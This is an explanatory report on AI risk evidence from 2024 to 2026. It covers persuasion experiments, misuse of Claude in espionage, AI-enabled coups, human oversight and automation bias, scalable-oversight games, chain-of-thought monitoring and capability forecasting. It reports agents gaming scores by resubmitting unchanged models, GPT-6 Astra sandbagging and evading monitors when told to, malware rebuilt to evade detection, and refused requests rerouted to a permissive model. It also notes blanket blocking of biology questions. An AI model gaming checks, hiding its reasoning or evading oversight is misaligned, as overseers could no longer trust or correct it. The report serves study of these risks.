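| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The advantage came mostly from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

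In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again months later, the effect on donations had disappeared. The AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. A single conversation therefore has little lasting influence, although a campaign with an AI system could afford to hold another the day before a vote.

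The study compared AI with people, rather than people who had AI with people who didn't, so it does not measure uplift in the strict sense. It shows that an organisation could replace skilled persuaders with AI, at least in text conversations with strangers who have agreed to take part, though in ordinary life people can stop reading.

### Which users gain most

Novices gained most on written problems, but the laboratory trial did not find any kind of participant who benefited more than the others. Even heavy users of the models were no more successful at growing cells than light users. Skill is also a poor predictor of risk in hacking. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave a risk score to each of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The users' technical skill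 correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation.

The highest-scoring users got Claude to work inside networks they had already entered, instead of only writing tools beforehand. The espionage group received the maximum score, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk users. Unlike them, it had built software that let Claude chain the techniques together. The share of users with a medium or higher score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year studied to 56 per cent in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the sample includes only users whom Anthropic caught.

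These results suggest that people gain most when the AI system supplies what they lack. A criminal with a laptop and an internet connection may lack only expertise and labour, and an AI agent can provide both. A novice who wants to make a biological weapon also lacks materials and hands-on laboratory skill, so better answers help less. A state laboratory already has both, so well-resourced groups may gain a lot from a model that is only somewhat better than its predecessor.

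### Why the combination is harder to predict than the model

Developers test a model before release, but far more people then use it, and they want different things from it. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would think of a dangerous way to use a model. A team of 50 testers drawn from the same population would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of including such a person, while 100 million users would include about 10,000. Real testers are more skilled than the average user, which narrows this gap but probably doesn't close it. The players who got a fantasy game to discuss any topic were an early, harmless example.

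The espionage campaign mostly used ordinary open-source security programs, and a tester who examined each of Claude's tasks separately would have seen routine work. The dangerous capability came from how the attackers combined the tasks.

Users can also combine models. In May 2026, Anthropic found a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer service. The platform's developer had added a feature that redirected requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. Neither company could predict what the two models together would do for a researcher by testing only its own model.

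But users also get less out of models than testers do. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. In Hong's trial, 40 per cent of the participants with AI never showed a model a photograph of their work. A panel of subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, had predicted that 27 per cent of the participants with AI and 12 per cent of those without would complete the central tasks. The actual figures were 5 and 7 per cent.

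Users therefore add uncertainty in both directions. A developer who assumes that users will elicit everything the model can do will overestimate most of them and may still underestimate a few. Those few matter more for safety, and a trial with 77 people per group provides little evidence about the most resourceful person in a million.

### Obedience and the seizure of power

Making AI more obedient does not solve misuse, as the case of the email agent that carried out a fraud showed, and the worry is greatest when the person directing the AI is already powerful. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI companies could use advanced AI to seize power, even in established democracies. The paper considers systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

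*AI-enabled coups* points out that every past ruler, even a dictator, has depended on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse, delay or warn others. Suppose a coup needs 100 officials and each has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.6 per cent. If AI systems that never refuse or expose the plot replace 90 of the officials, that chance rises to about 60 per cent. Real officials influence each other, so the true figures would differ, but a plot is less likely to be exposed when fewer people are involved.

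Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove this check. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone who helps build a system could give it a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, even after the government or army adopts it. Or a few officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain power until they are strong enough to stage a coup. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that, if both sides of a political contest rely on the same few AI systems, the companies that control those systems could influence the result by deciding which positions the systems will argue for.

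The human check is weaker than the argument implies, because people can serve a plan they don't understand. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. The espionage group misled Claude in much the same way. Davidson and colleagues also base their conclusion on reasoning about institutions rather than on experiments, and it depends on AI systems far more capable and trusted than any that governments have relied on so far.

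Developers could restore part of the check by training AI systems to refuse illegal orders, but whoever controls the training could remove that safeguard. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend clear rules against misuse inside AI companies, audits for secret loyalties, and giving several independent institutions access to the best systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier, so that loyalties built into one developer's systems would not affect the whole state.

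The danger from people misusing AI and the danger from AI itself can be linked. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that attempting such a coup would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power, because the plotter would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily use other people to supervise it. But if the AI did hand power to the plotter, that would be some evidence that it was aligned with him.

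### What still holds misuse back

Defenders can use the same systems. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the data from the espionage campaign, and the company gives approved security workers access to capabilities that it blocks for others. Whether this is enough depends on who can act faster. In 2026 Anthropic found a group that it linked to Russian espionage. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer detected it. A defender who takes a day to block a program gains little if the attacker needs only an hour to change it. Defending against persuasion is harder still, because listeners cannot easily tell true claims from false ones.

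Materials and practical skill remain obstacles to building physical weapons. Hong's trial understates these obstacles because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and ingredients, which a criminal would have to obtain without attracting attention. In another case, from 2026, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and then test-fired the rocket. The test appears to have failed, which held the group back at least for a while. Within hours, the group asked Claude why, which also shows the persistence that people contribute when they work with AI.

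People who plan misuse can also be traced and deterred. Those who use a commercial AI service leave a record of their requests with the company, and they can lose their accounts, jobs or freedom. An AI agent acting on its own has no such things to lose. But bans are a weak deterrent. The operator of the virologists' platform regained access within days of being cut off, and within weeks was using accounts registered to new identities. Hackers who work for a state have little to fear from its police, and users who run a model on their own computers leave no record with a developer.

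Companies must also recognise misuse before they can act on it. Anthropic's 2026 report describes five biology cases, including work on making viruses more dangerous, but does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. The same experiments could help to produce a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked because skilled users can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. This also blocked scientists who had good reasons to ask. Anthropic has since concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users, because a request alone often does not reveal the user's intent.

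## Whether people can supervise systems that outperform them: evidence from 2024 to 2026

Vetting users can reduce misuse, but someone must still supervise an AI system while it works. The overseer has to see what the system does, understand it, decide in time whether to step in, and be able to correct or stop it. The IT manager did all four when catching the email agent deleting the clerk's messages in time to restore them. Failing at any one would have made the supervision fail. If each part works nine times out of ten, and the parts fail independently, supervision works only about two times out of three.

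*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. AI can widen the gap by doing more work, or work that is harder to follow, and can narrow it by helping people check the work. A gap can also remain when a company has the people and tools to check but decides that checking costs too much.

### The operator who only watches

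Industrial engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined process plants and aircraft cockpits, where a computer runs the process and a person stands by in case something goes wrong. Designers automate such work partly because they think operators are unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest.

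A person who only watches gradually loses the ability to take over. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with few adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct the error. Someone who only watches also takes over only when something is already wrong, when the job needs more skill than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone responding to an emergency doesn't have that time.

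After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then someone must notice if the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge described a more serious irony in which a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. She wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." The operator cannot verify each decision as fast as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. An operator whose judgment was not good enough to make the decisions may not be able to judge the results either.

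She did not conclude that all automation was unsafe. Operators can practise on simulators or run the plant by hand for part of each shift, and designers can make the computer work by methods and at a speed that people can follow. If a process can fail within seconds and no reliable automatic response exists, she thought nobody should build it unless the consequences of failure are acceptable. All of these remedies give up some of the savings or speed that automation was meant to provide.

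### Accepting what the machine suggests

An operator may also see the relevant information but fail to use it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as paying a false invoice that the software approved. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the software did not flag.

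Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Employers can therefore reduce over-reliance somewhat by making corrections easier. Having people decide before they see the AI's answer also helps. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they reduce it when they make checking the answer easier than doing the task alone.

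Agents make supervision harder because they produce so much work to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one step after another stop paying attention to what they approve. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and a proper check takes three minutes, the checks take ten hours. Users therefore take shortcuts. Even experienced programmers tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes automated tests.

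The European Union's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to interpret the outputs, guard against automation bias and override the system. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules don't address whether people can realistically do this for every decision. They also argue that overseeing AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. This claim is plausible, but they are arguing for a position, and much of their evidence comes from users' self-reports and from studies of other kinds of automation. They want developers to build in deliberate pauses, and employers to rotate overseers and maintain their skills.

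### When a person's judgment helps

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

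On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people alone outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

One team had found both patterns with the same experimental design:

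| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

In more than 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people are less able to tell good advice from bad on tasks where the AI outperforms them.

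This is a reason for concern about oversight, but the experiments did not measure oversight directly. About 85 per cent of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, usually after the AI had chosen from the same set. Most of the measures were also of average performance, while an overseer's main job is to stop serious errors. If a person checking the AI's answers on 100 hotel reviews corrects six mistakes but spoils ten right answers, accuracy falls by four points, as it did in the experiment. If she were checking payments instead, and each of the six mistakes would have cost £10,000 while each of her ten errors cost £100, she would have saved her employer £59,000.

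In other respects the experiments were easier than real oversight, because participants knew they had to judge each case and the AI was not acting on its own at high speed. The results are best read as evidence about one part of oversight, deciding when to overrule the AI.

Most of the AI in these experiments was older than today's chatbots, so the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53, but did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the data cannot show that this caused the improvement.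 AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and accept that errors may remain.

### Ten harmful actions in a million

Software can watch for longer than half an hour, so a company can use it to choose which actions a person should examine. How well this works depends on how rare the harmful actions are. Suppose that a company's agents take a million actions, of which 10 are harmful. The checking software catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The number of alarms is then

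real alarms = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real, even though the software judges 99 per cent of actions correctly. At two minutes each, examining all the alarms takes about 334 hours, or more than eight working weeks, and the overseer would find a harmful action about once every 34 hours. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an aid altogether. An overseer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99.9 per cent of the time but would stop none of the harmful actions.

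Checking at random is no better, because someone who examines 1,000 of the million actions has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a harmful one.

Raising the catch rate from 99 to 100 per cent would barely change the overseer's workload. Flagging only 0.01 per cent of harmless actions would reduce the false alarms to about 100, and about one alarm in eleven would then be real. The company could also limit what the agents can do. If only 1,000 of the million actions could cause serious harm, and all 10 harmful ones were among them, the original software could check just those and raise about 20 alarms, half of them real. Ashby's law suggests the same remedy, reducing the disturbances the overseer must answer.

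All this assumes that the system is not trying to hide the harmful actions and that the overseer finds out in time. OpenAI learned in July 2026 that its agents had probably attacked another company, but only about a week after the attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on its new flagship model, describes internal monitoring that alerts people who can stop the work.

Even then, stopping a system may cause problems. Bainbridge noted that an operator can shut down some processes with little loss, but has to stabilise others, such as an aircraft in flight. Likewise, stopping an agent that is drafting letters does little harm, but stopping one that has moved half of a hospital's records could be harmful.

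### Overseers weaker than the system

The false-alarm calculation kept the checker's accuracy fixed, but in practice accuracy is likely to fall as the overseer becomes less able relative to the system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using four games in which one language model tried to defeat another's oversight. They rated the models' general ability on a scale like the one used for chess players, where a 400-point lead means that people would be expected to prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

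Engels and colleagues used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap. They allowed for a chain of intermediate models, each supervising a stronger one, where this would help.

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Mafia, a party game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Debate, in which the overseer judges between two models | 51.7% |
| Finding flaws that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
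| Preventing an AI's escape in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. All four rates fall further as the gap in ability grows. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a similar finding from earlier experiments in which weak models judged strong ones. Oversight worked in some conditions but failed when the gap was too large.

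In every game except the one with hidden flaws, greater general ability improved the overseer's play more than its opponent's. Developers may therefore do much better than these percentages suggest if their overseers are only slightly weaker than the systems they supervise.

None of the overseers was a person, and the opponents misbehaved because the researchers had told them to. The games were also simple, and people could often spot the hidden flaws easily. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often people would lose control of a real system, but they are evidence that a method that works across a small gap may fail across a large one.

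### Reading a model's reasoning

An overseer who cannot judge a decision by its result may still be able to judge how the system reached it. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers read it, mostly with the help of software, because it is in ordinary language and can show what a model intends before it acts. In one experiment at Anthropic, an agent resubmitted the same trained model for scoring in the hope of a luckier result. In its chain of thought, the agent described the process as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Without that reasoning, the list of submissions could have passed for an honest attempt to replicate a finding.

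A model's written reasoning is not a complete record of how the model works, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that it may not reflect what drove an agent's actions. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called monitoring this reasoning valuable but "fragile".

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitoring a model's chain of thought had become less reliable. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model had more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack quotes the system card as calling the decline in monitorability "substantial".

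OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and took this to suggest that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also stressed that the evidence came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. In its other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior.

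The first finding makes that last comparison hard to interpret. If the flags depend partly on what a model writes in its reasoning, a model that writes less incriminating text could receive fewer flags without behaving better. OpenAI's monitoring also covers the model's actions, and several other tests showed improvement, so better behavior probably explains part of the difference. A week after the release, the company added to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting.

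Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "looped" Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune they feared other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning readable.

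### AI help for the overseer

Overseers can use AI too. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes several methods meant to let a weaker judge reliably supervise a stronger system. For example, a model can criticise its own answer, or two models can argue opposite sides of a question. Such methods can let the judge check possible errors instead of searching for them. A programmer might need a week to look for a flaw in 10,000 lines of code, but only a few minutes to check whether a model has pointed out a real one.

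Engels and colleagues cite experiments in which interacting with a stronger model made judges more accurate. They also warn that two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments give some support to the second worry, because the volume of claims predicted success better than their accuracy did. Debate helps most when the judge can verify the claims.

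Developers may also be able to hand over part of safety research to AI. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported in 2026 that AI agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 a broader task in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents had to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs and complying with harmful requests.

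Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public tests for the fault in question and rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

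For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, and the human proposals 20 per cent on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. The agents' advantage over the best human proposal on deception was only about 20 per cent. Agents that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as those that chose their own, so people may have contributed most by choosing what to measure.

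The experiment closest to supervising a more capable model used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the two models scored 156 and 158 on a general index of capability, so the result is weak evidence about supervising much more capable models. Chen and colleagues also measured only the ten faults and did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

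Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the records of 1,601 attempts by the agents, including their chains of thought, and found cheating in 39. Most of these involved resubmitting an unchanged model, and none of the 39 became a reported result. Anthropic believes it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal such attempts, but warns that this may not be true of future models. If the reasoning of later models reveals less, as OpenAI found with Astra, the same check will miss more cheating.

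Public tests also made this work unusually easy to supervise. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research includes important tasks without clear criteria for success, and that many of these are hard to supervise. They worry that automated research will contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent tries to sabotage it. An undetected error could be worse than finding no way to make the next system safe, because the team would believe that it had succeeded.

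## Attempts to forecast what the next model can do, 2025 and 2026

Overseers could prepare for a more capable system if its developers knew beforehand what it would be able to do. Since 2024, researchers have moved from forecasting losses and average scores to forecasting individual abilities, both before and during training.

### Tests that do not follow the curve

Gadre and colleagues had predicted an average score on 17 tests, after setting aside 29 others on which their smallest models did little better than guessing. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46 and checked how many followed a simple curve, such as

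y = a × e^(cx) + b

Here y is the score, x measures how badly the model predicts text, and a, b and c are constants that the researcher estimates from smaller models. Only 18 of the 46 tests, or 39 per cent, improved in this smooth way. The other 28 fell into five groups:

| Pattern | What happens to the score as models get better at predicting text |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It rises and then falls, or the reverse |
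| Noisy | It improves, but individual models lie far from the trend |
| Trendless | It shows no clear relation to the loss |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat, then climbs steeply |

The breakthrough pattern is what Wei and colleagues called emergence.

The 39 per cent figure comes from ordinary academic tests and models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, so it is not the chance that a developer could foresee a dangerous ability in a frontier model. Some tests may also look irregular only because the models compared were too similar. In a second collection of models that Lourie and colleagues examined, scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend because the models' losses were too close together, but the trend was visible in Gadre's models, which covered a wider range. Other differences are harder to explain by the range of models. Scores on CommonsenseQA followed a clean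 curve in the second collection but rose and fell in Gadre's, where the questions had fewer answer choices.

The choice of validation data, the held-out text used to measure loss, can even reverse a conclusion. Gadre's team had trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes code. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models did better for a given loss on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. When they measured loss on samples of 100 programming languages instead, the C4 models did better for a given loss, even though the models and their answers were the same.

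A likely reason is that a model predicts text unusually well if it resembles the text it trained on. Consider two hypothetical models:

| Trained on | Loss on web pages | Loss on code | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 2.8 | 2.0 | 60% |
| Web pages and code | 2.9 | 1.5 | 60% |

The second model looks better on a chart of score against web loss, because it reaches 60 per cent despite a higher loss, and the first looks better on a chart of score against code loss for the same reason. A forecaster who drew a curve from models of one kind would misjudge models of the other, and developers change their training data with almost every generation.

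### Identical recipes, different abilities

Two models with the same size and data can end up with different abilities because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order. Both depend on a number called the seed. Developers rarely train a large model more than once, so they don't see what another seed would have produced.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not, with few scoring in between. As size increased, the share of successful models and their average score both rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

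Suppose that the chance of learning a skill is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent at four increasing model sizes, and that a developer trains one model at each size. About 54 per cent of the time, the results show a single jump from failure to success, which may fall between any two neighbouring sizes. About 39 per cent of the time, a larger model fails at something that a smaller one could do. The developer might see a threshold or a puzzling setback, although the chance of learning the skill rose steadily with size.

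This is a third position in the dispute over whether sudden abilities are a mirage. Schaeffer and colleagues had traced many jumps to the choice of measure, but Zhao and colleagues still found two groups of runs when they used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. They also found a real threshold, though it was lower than a chart of single runs would suggest. When they added layers to a model of fixed width, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, but most runs did not succeed until the model was well past that size. The threshold therefore marked the smallest size at which a model could learn the skill.

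Repeating this with large models would cost too much, so the researchers took two open models from the Qwen2.5 family, reset part of their upper layers 80 times, and trained them again on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mix, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around or above that level. This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment because the researchers reset only some layers instead of training the models from scratch. The low-scoring runs also failed mainly because they didn't give answers in the required form, which is a modest skill.

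In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia language models, which other researchers had trained. The models have between 14 million and 410 million parameters. There are ten at each size, each trained from a different random seed, with many copies saved during training. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to continue a repeated string, but some smaller models never did. The training step at which the ability appeared varied with the seed, but on average it was earlier in larger models. The probability of the right answer stayed very low until that point, then jumped between one saved copy and the next.

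The researchers traced the jump to attention, the mechanism by which a model selects which earlier tokens to use. They took the attention patterns of 16 components from the first copy that could do the task and imposed them on the copy just before it. The earlier copy then showed most of the improvement. Learning which tokens to use was therefore the main obstacle in these tasks, and when each model learned this was partly random.

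Even a perfect theory of how size and data affect a model's skills might give a company only a probability that its next model, which it will train once, will have a given skill. Chance mattered little in these experiments when models were comfortably large enough to learn a skill. It mattered most when they were barely large enough, and the skills that are new in the next model are likely to be of this kind.

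### Warning signs during training

A developer who cannot forecast an ability before training might still be able to forecast it during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tried this with induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. For example, a model that has read "Marie Curie" uses induction if it predicts "Curie" after the next "Marie".

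Small models learn this in two stages. First, one part of the network learns to record which token came before each token, such as "Marie" before "Curie". Another part can then learn to use that record to find whatever came after the last "Marie". The first stage is useful as a forecast only if the second reliably follows it, so Howe measured the delay between them.

Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Induction appeared between step 5,650 and step 7,400. The models acquired induction in almost the same order as they completed the first stage, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would be a perfect match. Completion of the first stage gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of the training run. A rule based on loss ranked the models equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, when the ability was already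 appearing.

Howe then used half of the 30 models to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, which contained the right step for all 15 of the others. A forecaster who knew only the general range would have needed a 1,750-step window to cover all 30, so the early sign made the forecast almost six times as precise. With the rule fixed in advance, the window also contained the right step for all ten new models with a wider network, and for nine of ten that learned a different artificial language.

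Two further experiments broke the rule. In a language where looking at the previous token is useful in itself, the warning went off in all ten runs in which Howe had made induction impossible. Requiring some early improvement in copying as well removed these false alarms. Changing the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) or the number of examples per step could more than double the delay. But the warning still came about 84 per cent of the way to the ability, which gives

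step at which the ability appears ≈ 1.19 × step of the warning

This version of the rule then passed a test on five new models. If the rule held for a frontier model that gained an ability on day 90 of training, the developer would have about two weeks' notice.

Nobody has shown that it holds there. Howe tested one simple ability, in models small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card, and registered the predictions in a public repository rather than with a third party. The method also requires knowing which early stage to watch for. Researchers know this for induction, but not for most abilities that worry them, such as finding flaws in other people's software. A company that trains one large model also doesn't have 30 models on which to calibrate the delay.

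### What small models can reveal

Developers tend to distrust experiments on small models because the results often don't hold for large ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) think most of these failures come from hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate. The team, from Meta and New York University, trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million.

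When the researchers tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they could not fit a scaling law. With 64 combinations they could fit an imprecise one, and with 256 an accurate one. Small models are more sensitive to their settings. Only 7.9 per cent of the combinations brought a model with 4 million parameters close to its best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent for one with 134 million. Four random combinations therefore have about a 28 per cent chance of including a good one for the smaller model and a 73 per cent chance for the larger one. This makes the results too uneven to form a curve, even if the best possible results would.

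Even with good tuning, the fitted laws worked only for models up to about ten times as large as those in the fit. Beyond that, the forecast came to depend on the loss that no amount of scaling can remove, and estimates of that loss varied greatly from one sample of runs to another. The two versions of the Chinchilla formula had also given different values for it.

Lourie and colleagues predict abilities from loss by relying on a broader version of what Du and colleagues found. Mayilvahanan and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on the same data with equal loss have about equal capabilities, even when their architecture or settings differ. Lourie's team assumed this and made only a small check, in which two architectures fell on the same line on several easy tests. The assumption is consistent with the CoQA reversal, where the training data had changed.

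This regularity lets a researcher choose between two designs without knowing what abilities either will produce. The design that reaches each loss with less compute also reaches the matching abilities with less compute, though the regularity doesn't show what those abilities are. It probably holds better for broad tests than for single skills, because the random seed used in training can determine whether a model learns a particular skill while barely changing its average error.

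### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published "Perplexity and Intelligence", which gave outsiders a rare look at how far loss had fallen in a frontier company's models. He described pretraining as the main source of a model's intelligence and later training as a way to bring out what is already there. He therefore considered loss, which he also called log-perplexity, the best single measure of progress.

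The figures come from text that the models had not trained on, taken from OpenAI's internal code. Code is more repetitive than ordinary prose, so they are not comparable with Chinchilla's loss of about 1.94. A loss L corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−L) for the token that actually comes next, assuming the usual natural logarithms:

| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki reports |
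|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning, which led to later reasoning models |
| Below 0.8 | More than 45% | "Transformative" abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | About 50% | Expected: further transformative abilities, of unknown kinds |

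The probability rises by only ten percentage points between the chatbot of 2022 and the model that solved open problems. A reader could not have predicted the third column from the second. Pachocki stressed that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI had been testing its models on unsolved math problems for more than a year. After it switched to the model at 0.76, solutions began to arrive one after another, and staff mathematicians found it surreal to read answers to questions they had long thought about.

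Pachocki thinks research on deep learning could change just as suddenly, and that AI systems could conceivably produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He attributed the steep fall in loss during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and in smaller part to automation. He wrote that he doesn't know what new abilities will appear in the window from 0.68 to 0.7, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. This is partly why he wants developers to agree on limits tied to loss.

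The claim about the window is hard to check as a forecast because it names no specific ability. Almost any impressive new ability would seem to confirm it, although a model at 0.69 that was much like its predecessor would count against it. The earlier rows are descriptions that OpenAI gave models after seeing what they could do.

### What the loss leaves out

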